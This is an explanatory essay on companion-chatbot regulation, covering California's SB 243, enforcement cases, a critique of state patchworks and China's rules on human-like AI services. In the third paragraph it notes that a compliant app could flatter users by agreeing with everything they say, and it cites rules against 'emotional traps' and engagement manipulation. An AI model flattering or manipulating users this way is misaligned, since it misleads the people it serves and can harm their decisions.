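California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can sustain a social relationship with a user, but not bots that companies use only for customer service. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot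 isn't human and that they should take a break.

People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they don't have to wait for a regulator to act. In this respect, the law is stronger than California's rules on service bots, which only public prosecutors can enforce directly.

The law doesn't require a chatbot to be accurate or forbid it to flatter. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. A companion app can therefore comply by showing its notices and following its suicide procedure, while agreeing with everything an adult user says.

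The enforcement that Mills describes has mostly been on grounds other than accuracy, including settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine against Replika in Italy under European privacy law. These cases can make an AI companion business more expensive to run, but a privacy fine gives a company no particular reason to contradict its users.

Some critics think legislators are moving too fast. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of rules that would be hard to follow and would not protect children well. She favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age checks and bans. Her argument has some force for reminders and warnings, because a company has to build them separately for each state's rules even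 if nobody has shown that they work. It is weaker for publishing test results, since one set could serve every state.

China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, and their drafters paid more attention to engagement. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from making psychological control, addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also prohibited false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, and "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

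The draft also required companion services to let people leave easily. This rule would apply to apps like those De Freitas and colleagues audited, and an inspector could repeat that audit with a few hundred test conversations. It would be much harder to check whether a chatbot had led someone into an unreasonable decision, because the inspector would first have to decide what a reasonable one was.
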